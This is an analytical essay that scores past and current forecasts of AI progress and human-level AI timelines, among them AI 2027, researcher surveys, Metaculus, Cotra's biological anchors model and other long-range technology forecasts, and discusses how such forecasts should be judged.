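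In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much in November. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. The August forecast was far off even though it looked only three months ahead, partly because outsiders couldn't see what was already happening inside Anthropic.

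The METR estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic had some of the supporting analysis removed from the published version. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also cites two economists who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. His main objection is to the length of the tasks that AI can complete in *AI 2027*. Using OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own research work, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long.

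Some of that gap arises because the numbers measure different things. The scenario used METR's definition of task length, which is based on how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. The scenario came with a warning that real work might give different results. Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. So at a success rate near one half, the manageable task is several hours long instead of a quarter of an hour.

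A hundredfold error in task length is fewer than seven doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months, the scenario would be only a little over two years early. Naam argues that task lengths are growing more slowly on real work, which would make the error in time larger. A reader in November 2026 could therefore find the scenario's dates five months too late, judging by the overall speed of progress at Anthropic, or at least two years too early, judging by the work that AI could reliably finish at OpenAI.

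### Public statements about 2025

Most people who predict AI progress in public make remarks in interviews or on social media rather than publish scenarios with numbers. Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects such remarks every year and grades the ones that have come due.

Her latest collection has grades for 11 statements about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or mostly false. Eight of those nine overestimated AI. They include Elon Musk's remark that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, a claim that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, and a prediction that AI would score 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score was about 37%. The correct statement came from Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, who said that no system would manage more than four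 of a set of demanding tasks he had agreed on with another researcher.

The ninth false statement was Taylor's own 2023 suggestion that by 2025 AI might be able to solve a particular word puzzle but would probably still fail on a similar one that people find easy. She now thinks she underestimated language models, especially those trained to reason at length.

Taylor points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect striking progress, a selection effect like the one in public dates for human-level AI. She also chose the statements by hand and calls them a convenience sample. Eight errors out of nine in one direction are therefore good evidence about the predictions that get noticed but poor evidence about what people in the field believed.

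The verdicts also don't reflect how confident people were. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2025. Taylor rightly marks this false, but the forecast's Brier score of 0.36 is poor but not terrible. If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026, the event happened less than a year after the forecast's deadline.

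Even a forecast's target date can be unclear. Taylor first gave 2035 as the target date for a prediction that a century's progress would happen within a decade. A reader pointed out that the decade was meant to start whenever AI became powerful enough, so she replaced the entry with a different prediction from the same group.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made the most disputed of these statements. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. The forecast gave a clear number and a target date, but Taylor had to grade it "False in the relevant sense" because Amodei had not said which code he meant or how to measure it.

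Readers of her post suggested several ways to do so.

| What the 90% refers to | Standing in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| All lines of code written anywhere | Nobody measured it |
| Lines of code at Anthropic | False, according to an assessment that a reader cited |
| Code that large technology companies merged into their products | Probably false, in Taylor's view |
| Economically useful code | Probably false, in one reader's view |

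Taylor rejects counting all lines because anyone could write a short script that generates millions of them. The reader who raised the point replied that "amount of code" still naturally means lines, and that Amodei was talking about jobs, so he presumably meant code that somebody would pay for. Taylor and the reader also disagreed about whether testing the claim only at Anthropic is charitable to Amodei. Anthropic's staff have good reason to use their own product, but AI may write a larger share of the code at companies whose programs are mostly routine variations on old ones.

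No reading in the table makes the claim clearly true by its deadline, so "false" is a fair verdict. The choice of reading matters more for working out how many months too early Amodei was. A checker would have to choose one measure and follow it until it passed 90%, and different measures could pass 90% years apart.

Anthropic has made a similar but larger prediction, that "powerful AI" that matches the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields will arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that more precise wording and some intermediate predictions would have been better. Readers already disagree about what the prediction requires. One of Taylor's commenters thinks it covers only work that a laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, which would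 exclude prize-winning discoveries because those take years.

### Forecasters who scored themselves

A few people avoid these arguments by writing down numerical forecasts in advance. In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, answered an AI Digest survey about the end of 2025. She came third out of 421 forecasters. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

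| Question | Latest value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
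| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were far from typical, as most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of the group expected human-level AI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. Yet the forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Their forecasts were too high on one benchmark, too low on two and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of results gave no reason to prefer either group's long-range dates.

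The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for computer security, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on each question. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

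Cotra's errors also ran in different directions. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. She had multiplied a baseline of about $4.5 billion by a little under four. The true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion, and the same multiple would have given about $24 billion. The old baseline explains roughly half of her error, and faster growth than she expected explains the rest.

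In January 2026 she estimated the chances of ten AI feats by the end of that year, giving five of them about 80% and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence has an interim score of these forecasts from August.

| Kind of task | Easier version (80%) | Harder version (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Done | Not done |
| Organising events | Unclear (a child's birthday party) | Not done (a wedding) |
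| Making films | Not done, but close | Not done |
| Designing games | Probably done | Not done |
| Mathematics | Done (hardest Olympiad problem) | Arguably done (a publishable paper) |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number reached by mid-August doesn't show that on its own. If each milestone had a constant chance of happening throughout the year, her probabilities implied between three and four by then, and four had happened, two of them doubtful. She may have expected most of them late in the year, which would make four by August more surprising. Checking forecasts early also favours "yes" outcomes, as Lehmann found.

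Her impression has better support within single subjects. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on schedule in making films and organising events. By early March she also thought one of her numerical forecasts was much too cautious. Her median forecast had been that by the end of the year, AI could complete software tasks 24 hours long half the time. She adds that she picked feats partly because they were easy to specify, and that such feats tend to be easier for AI.

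Revenue forecasts have erred in different directions depending on the forecaster. The survey's respondents were much too low for 2025, and *AI 2027* was slightly low. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched a rate of about $100 billion a year, and a two-year scorecard of the essay found revenue well behind that in spring 2026, at $60 billion on the most generous count. Anthropic's revenue was $20 billion at the time and growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it alone would pass $60 billion in six months, so the scorecard's verdict could have changed by the autumn.

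A reader also can't correct the forecasts of someone like Cotra by assuming that she is generally too hopeful or too cautious. For 2025, lowering all her numbers would have improved most of her benchmark forecasts but made her revenue forecast worse. For 2026, moving all her predictions earlier would help with mathematics, but it would also move up the predicted date of an AI-planned wedding, which still seemed a long way off in August.

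## Forecast dates for human-level AI that keep moving

Nobody can score most of the recent forecasts of human-level AI yet, because their target dates haven't arrived. But several people and groups have made more than one forecast since 2016, so we can measure how far their dates moved and ask why.

The table gives median dates, but the forecasters defined the event differently. Both Metaculus questions require a system that passes a Turing test and explains its choices. According to Alexander, the "weakly general" system must also pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The "first general" system must answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. The dates for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have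 changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast date | Median date | Date shift since last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Mid-2016 | 2061 | – |
| AI researchers | Same | Mid-2022 | About 2060 | −0.2 |
| AI researchers | Same | October 2023 | 2047 | −11 |
| AI researchers | Same | December 2024 | 2042 | −4 |
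| AI researchers (separate survey) | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | Late 2019 | 2060 | – |
| Ajeya Cotra | AI does everything as well as people | 2020 | 2052 | – |
| Ajeya Cotra | Same, with a lower bar | 2022 | 2040 | −6 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Metaculus | Same | July 2026 | August 2028 | 1.5 |
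| Metaculus | First general AI system | August 2025 | July 2032 | – |
| Metaculus | Same | July 2026 | October 2032 | 0.3 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| Kokotajlo | Same | January 2025 | 2027 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo | Same | January 2026 | December 2030 | 3.5 |
| Kokotajlo | Same | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | −6 |
| Lifland | Same as Kokotajlo | July 2022 | 2050 | – |
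| Lifland | Same | April 2025 | 2031 | −7 |
| Lifland | Same | January 2026 | January 2035 | 4.7 |
| Lifland | Same | April 2026 | About mid-2033 | −6 |
| LEAP experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | – |

Date shifts are yearly rates, so they exaggerate changes over short periods. The last shift of −6 for Kokotajlo and Lifland means their dates moved about 18 months earlier in three months.

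For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues' method of combining the answers gives 2061, while Zhang and colleagues' gives 2058. Some pages give 2056, which may also come from a different method. The date for the 2022 survey comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports that its own date of 2047 is thirteen years earlier than the previous round's. The newest survey's results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered it in December 2024.

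LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that the event happens this century, so it is not comparable with the other medians. The experts' median chance of it happening this century was 80%. The panel therefore gave the event about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and its date for an even chance would be later.

### New respondents and new questions

A survey's average forecast can change without anyone changing their mind, because the mix of respondents can change. In the 2016 survey, researchers with first degrees from Asian universities expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North American universities expected it in 74. If a survey had only these two groups and the Asian-educated share rose from 30% to 50%, the average of the two figures, weighted by each group's share, would fall from 61 years to 52.

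The 2023 survey drew on more publication venues than the 2022 survey, so the 13-year shift between their forecasts could reflect a change of opinion, a change in who answered, or both. Comparing only responses from the original two venues would be better evidence of whether opinion changed.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by contacting the 2016 respondents again in 2019. Forty-nine people answered the same question in the same form both times, about 3.35 years apart, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. That is a date shift of 4.2, though with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant.

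The new respondents in 2019 gave 2060, two years later than the recalculated date for 2016. But they had an easier definition, which required machines to do 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task. An easier target should get an earlier date, so what Zhang and colleagues treat as stable opinion may be a move towards later dates, as in the group of 49.

Definitions also complicate comparisons with older surveys. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys of this kind since 1972. The combined dates mostly fell between 2035 and 2050, but those since 2016 mostly fell between 2040 and 2070. Grace and colleagues deliberately used a more demanding definition than an earlier survey, which asked for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That change probably explains some of the later dates since 2016.

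Individual forecasters change their questions too. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, and in 2023 he gave 2027 as the median for automating 99% of remote jobs. The AI Futures Project places both on one graph of his dates for human-level AI. It also lists medians of 2070 for 2018 and 2050 for early 2020, but these are guesses based on the 30% and 40% chances he gave for 2040.

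In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already made this assumption, while others had not thought much about it. Forecasts that leave out possible government intervention give earlier dates than those that allow for it, so the series will probably have a small break after August.

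Newspapers created another apparent change by mixing two statistics. The title of *AI 2027* gave roughly its authors' most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, because the possible dates extend much further after the most likely year than before it. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, and some attributed Lifland's settings in the group's model to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026.

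### Do forecasters keep it at a comfortable distance?

A forecaster who always places human-level AI the same number of years away has a date shift of 1. In the researcher surveys, the median forecast instead fell from 45 years away in 2016 to about 38 in 2022, 23 in 2023 and 17 in 2024. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier in eight and a half years, a date shift of −2.2. The date for automating all occupations moved earlier even faster, with a shift of −4.7.

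Kokotajlo's dates don't fit either. His forecast stayed at 2027 for more than two years, then moved by three and a half years in a single year.

Only the Metaculus question on weakly general AI comes close. Its date was 20 months away in August 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026. Even here the pattern is recent, since Alexander reports that the date was 2055 when the question opened. The slippage could also have a practical explanation, because the date will slip if nobody organises the required tests, however capable the models become. One of the site's leading forecasters wrote in 2022 that he worried less about whether an AI could pass all the tests than about whether any particular AI would take them.

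Even if forecast dates had moved one year later for every year that passed, that wouldn't have proved bad faith, because a forecaster who believes human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year would move the date at the same rate.

### Do they respond to evidence?

The forecasts moved most around the time of notable advances in AI. The researchers' date became 13 years earlier between a survey taken just before ChatGPT's release and one taken about a year after it. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI became much earlier around April 2022, when Google published PaLM, a language model that was better than GPT-3 mainly because it was trained with more computing power. A month later DeepMind described Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm.

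Neither system surprised people who already believed that more computing power would bring better models. One Metaculus forecaster explained that the results were predictable but still removed uncertainty, which is a good reason to change a probability. The earlier moves are harder to justify. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, forecasters moved the date from 2055 to 2033, then pushed it back about 15 years for what Alexander calls "approximately no reason", then moved it even earlier in 2022.

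Kokotajlo suggested at the time that forecasters often change their dates because they have thought harder about the arguments, but tend to do that thinking just after a famous release. In 2022 his own dates moved earlier, partly because he had sat down to build models after starting a job at OpenAI.

The AI Futures Project gives reasons for most of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's changes. Lifland moved his forecast to 2050 in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU. He moved it to 2032 in late 2024 because of early versions of the group's own model and strong scores on a test of AI research skills. In mid-2025 he moved it later, after corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He made all these changes in response to evidence, but he attributes a move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly to spending time around people who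 expected AI sooner. That is weaker evidence, especially since he had earlier discounted such people's views because they were a selected group.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Both men had concluded from new METR measurements that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5.

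Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought AI would have to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced this to one-year tasks after being impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. If the doubling time stays constant, about a third of his 18-month move seems to come from the lower requirement and most of the rest from the faster trend.

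*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a wider swing of the same kind. In October 2025, many people thought that AI agents were too unreliable to use and that progress required a major new technique. Two months later, tens of thousands of programmers were praising agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin had just finished preparing a video on why experts had moved their dates later, and he calls it perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles.

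Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose steadily. Wiblin says the index's growth sped up in September 2024 and continued at the faster rate into mid-2026.

That suggests some overreaction, but a broad index can miss what matters to a particular forecast. Both men think that automated programming will lead to human-level AI, so a sudden improvement in programming agents should move their dates even if average benchmark scores stay on trend. Other forecasters may see the same scores and keep their dates. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster benchmark gains. It also points out that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI can expect fast gains and still give a late date.

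According to Alexander, Cotra gave four reasons for moving her forecast from 2052 to 2040. About one and a half of them amounted to finding GPT models more impressive than expected. Another one and a half were corrections to her model, such as the cost of computing in 2020, and the last was a lower bar for what counted.

### Changes that a forecaster can foresee

A forecaster should not be able to predict which way her own forecast will move. Suppose she gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. If she expects new evidence to raise this to 60% next year, she already has a reason to say 60% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might give next year, weighted by how likely she is to give each one.

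The rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date. A median date can drift later without the forecaster having made a mistake. Suppose a forecaster believes that human-level AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median wait of 30 years. Her average wait is about 44 years, because some possible waits are very long. There is a 98% chance that it won't arrive in the next year, in which case both her median and average dates move one year later. There is a 2% chance that it will, in which case her average date was about 43 years too late. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, so her average date has no predictable movement. But an observer who looks only at years without human-level AI will see both dates move later every year.

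A long run of changes in one direction is a warning sign if the forecaster could have predicted them. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be 1 in 16. That is suggestive at most, and in the second half of 2025 he moved his median later. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later four times in a row between January 2025 and January 2026, then moved it earlier in spring 2026. When the AI Futures Project announced that last change, it said it had told readers it would update in both directions.

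A forecast can also move too much. If the changes in a probability are unpredictable, their squares add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves, where *p* is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected total is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and up to 90% again has already reached 3 × 0.16 = 0.48. Totals this high suggest overreaction if they occur often.

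One can apply this roughly to Lifland's estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2036. He put it at a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022, and his median of January 2035 at the start of 2026 implies slightly more than 50%. The squared changes add up to about 0.10, compared with an expected lifetime total of 0.09 from a starting point of 10%. His forecast has therefore already moved as much as it should on average before resolving, even without counting the ups and downs between these dates. One forecaster proves little, though, since a real surprise would move a forecast just as much.

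Forecasters should also expect to become more certain over time. When a reader asked whether a year of new data would narrow the range of forecast dates for an automated coder, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". The range could still widen if progress were slower than expected, because the remaining probability would then be spread over more years.

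### Checking the biological anchors model by its inputs

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI With Biological Anchors*, shows how she calculated her forecast date, so readers can check more than the date itself. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. She couldn't know this directly, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, the "anchors". One was based on the computing power of a human brain, and another on all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution.

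She then estimated how quickly the available computation would grow. That depends on how much companies spend, how fast chips get cheaper and how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Her forecast is the date when the available computation reaches the required amount.

By 2026 people could compare several of these inputs with what had happened. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) draws on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices. They left out the growing length of training runs and underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they expected. Overall, they expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

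The observed total is three times the expected one. Algorithms account for a factor of about 2.3 and everything else for about 1.3, so roughly three-quarters of the error came from algorithms on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something that nobody has trained. That assumption explains about a third of her error on algorithms. The rest comes from using AlexNet as a guide, since later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones.

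A simplified calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and Alexander puts the gap to human-level AI at a factor of about 10¹². Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 22 years, by 2042, while 10.7-fold growth would close it in 12, by 2032. When Crox put the observed figures into Davidson's model, its date moved similarly, from 2043 to 2030.

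Alexander concludes that the method was sound and one input ruined the result, though he acknowledges that the anchors may have landed near a sensible value by luck. Nobody can check how much computation human-level AI requires until it exists, so the corrected date of 2030 still depends on the least certain part of the model. At the observed growth rate, each tenfold increase in the required computation delays the date by about a year. Using only the evolution anchor, 10⁴⁵ operations, would move the simplified date from 2032 to 2041.

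*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, blames the method itself. Multiplying rough guesses works when each one is wrong by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five. But averaging several anchors doesn't help if the reasoning behind them has no connection to how AI develops. The reply compares Alexander's defence, that the extreme anchors cancel out, to trusting an economist whose growth forecast balances the return of Christ against the arrival of helpful aliens. It also notes that nematode worms account for most of the evolution anchor's estimate, and treats this as a reason to distrust the other anchors.

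The two sides also disagree about reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering. According to the reply, these models are the kind of new technique that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the report, had said would make calculations like the report's outdated. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count. But he thinks Yudkowsky was basically right to argue that human-level AI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra expected or because someone would invent better ones.

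Another objection, from the reader David Schneider-Joseph, seems more damaging. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports that Cotra assumed the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but the model starts counting algorithmic progress from 2020. Someone who had made the same assumption in 2000 would have counted twenty more years of progress, a factor of about 200 at Cotra's rate and more than a billion at the observed rate. The model's date can't be trusted because it depends on the year in which the assumption was made.

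Karnofsky defends Cotra's model more modestly in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepting most of the specific criticisms but valuing the model as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. It may fail even at that, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned that the range was too narrow because the model treated key growth rates as single known numbers.

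The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update contains a simpler model that people can check much sooner. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided. He expected this gain to double every five months, and he would expect an automated coder once AI made them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If he is right, programmers should be about three times as fast by January 2027. It will be hard to agree on the measurement, though. His starting figure of 2 is a compromise between a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic employees that gave 4.

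### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Some credible people think artificial general intelligence already exists. In the 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued that the leading language models were already general because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks, including ones their makers had not planned for. On this view, the models are early examples of general intelligence despite their many mistakes, much as the first electronic computers were slow but still general-purpose.

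Most of the forecasters in this section disagree and still place human-level AI in the future. Their definitions require AI to match or beat people at nearly everything. Wiblin accepts that AI completes some programming tasks that would take a professional days, but notes that it still struggles to run a shop or café. He also cites a rule of thumb from METR that, of the tasks on which a model succeeds half the time overall, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. A company can't replace its staff with a system that always fails at about a third of such tasks.

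The second view is better supported if human-level AI means doing nearly all the mental work people do, because handling many kinds of task is a much lower bar than doing them well enough to replace people. The choice of view greatly affects the record of old forecasts. The table treats every forecast as a best guess about the same event.

| Forecast | Date | If it arrived in 2023 | If it has not arrived by October 2026 |
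|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | 1994 | 29 years too early | At least 32 years too early |
| Michie's survey, 1972 | 2022 | 1 year too early | At least 4 years too early |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 2061 | 38 years too late | Open |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | 29 years too late | Open |
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 | 2027 | 4 years too late | Open |

If human-level AI arrived in 2023, the median forecast of computer scientists in 1972 was far more accurate than that of AI researchers in 2016. But even if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that it has arrived, the 2016 forecast isn't necessarily wrong, because those researchers were predicting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

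In 2016, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of human-level AI within nine years, by 2025. That date has arrived, so this part of their forecast can be scored. Its Brier score is 0.01 if human-level AI did not exist by then and 0.81 if it did.

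## Distance and accuracy in forecasts of other technologies and events

Few AI forecasts made twenty or more years ago named anything specific enough to score. Researchers have checked larger collections of forecasts about other technologies and world politics, some made 25 or 30 years ahead. Among forecasts made more than ten years ahead, the share judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the rules for deciding what is correct.

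### Military technology for 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018), who helped to run the US Army Research Laboratory, assessed 81 forecasts of warfare around 2020. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book of technical analysis, an Army planning project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Typical forecasts were that a robotic ground vehicle would act as a scout and that swarms of armed drones would destroy large numbers of targets.

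Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit in between. A forecast was entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had tested and qualified a working system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade and gave special weight to the graders who knew the field best.

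The average grade was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 81% of the forecasts were at least half true, and that 89% pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active.

Counting a forecast as correct if it came true "by 2020" inflates these figures, because it sets no earliest date. One forecast from 1996 was for a stealthy cruise missile, but the US Air Force already had one, the AGM-129, in the early 1990s. (Kott and Perconti reworded the forecasts, so the original may have been more demanding.) Some forecasts from different sources also contradicted each other. One was for an electromagnetic gun on a gunship and another was for no such guns on any ground or air platform, so one of the two was likely to be right whatever happened.

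Other choices could also have affected the score. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to grade, which probably raised it. They also removed caveats, changing "possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available", which probably lowered it. The graders judged the forecasts about two years before the target date, when missing technologies could still arrive.

Kott and Perconti think a more serious limitation is that they did not count the important technologies that nobody forecast. A forecaster could get a perfect grade by naming ten easy-to-predict developments, even if they missed fifty others that changed warfare.

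### How different rules produce 14% and 76%

All these military forecasts looked 20 to 29 years ahead, so they can't show whether accuracy falls with distance. Kott and Perconti therefore compare their result with earlier studies. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked forecasts that named the year of an event (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013). Albright asked a panel to judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000 (*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, 2002). Parente and Anderson-Parente revisited 18 statements from 1981 about mental health care.

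| Study | Distance | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1–10 years | Event within 30% of the distance | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–29 years | System existed by 2020 | 76% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | Happened, or did not, as forecast | 72% |
| Albright | 33 years | Panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |

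The studies in the table used different criteria for a correct forecast, shown in the third column, so the table doesn't establish that people forecast better 30 years ahead than five. Suppose that someone in 1996 forecast a technology for 2020, a distance of 24 years. If it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the technology met the deadline, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because they would accept only an arrival between about 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2025, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as wrong, and Fye and colleagues would count it as correct.

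An event also has more time to happen before a later deadline, so forecasters with no particular skill could score better on 30-year forecasts than on five-year ones.

Only Fye and colleagues applied the same rule to forecasts across a range of distances. Of the nine features they examined, only distance and forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also found that predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late. Carie Mullins, a member of the team, wrote a longer report on the project in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her report found that extending measured trends gave more accurate dates than asking for opinions.

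The team excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% applies to forecasts of roughly 11 to 20 years. No other study in the table covers that range.

### The 30% rule

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it missed by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so an event that came eight years late would make only the ten-year forecast wrong.

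The rule is a fair test of whether a forecaster had the right idea of the pace of progress. If everything takes 20% longer than expected, delays grow in proportion to distance, but every forecast still passes. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, as measured for *AI 2027* in 2025, every forecast fails.

A rule that allows larger errors for longer-range forecasts is a poor one for anyone who needs to know the date. An army that retires its old tanks eight years before the new ones are ready has the same problem whether the forecast was made ten or thirty years earlier. Under such a rule, if typical errors grow from two years to six as the distance triples, the share of forecasts counted as correct may not change.

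The rule can hide a lot. Suppose, for example, that an event has the same chance of happening each year, and a forecaster who knows the median wait uses it to set the predicted date.

| Median wait | Chance of being correct within 30% | Chance of being correct within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 21% | 43% |
| 10 years | 21% | 21% |
| 30 years | 21% | 7% |

The forecaster's accuracy falls sharply with distance when the margin is fixed at three years, but stays the same under the 30% rule.

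This makes the drop from 38% to 14% more striking, because the longer forecasts failed more often despite having wider margins. Their errors must have grown faster than how far ahead they looked. They were also correct less often than the forecaster in the table, who has the considerable advantage of knowing the true median wait.

The rule allows little error in very short forecasts. A one-year forecast has a margin of less than four months, and if records give only the year of an event, a three-year forecast counts as correct only if the year is exactly right. This may be why forecasts of one to five years did no better than those of six to ten.

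### Are old long-range forecasts too vague to score?

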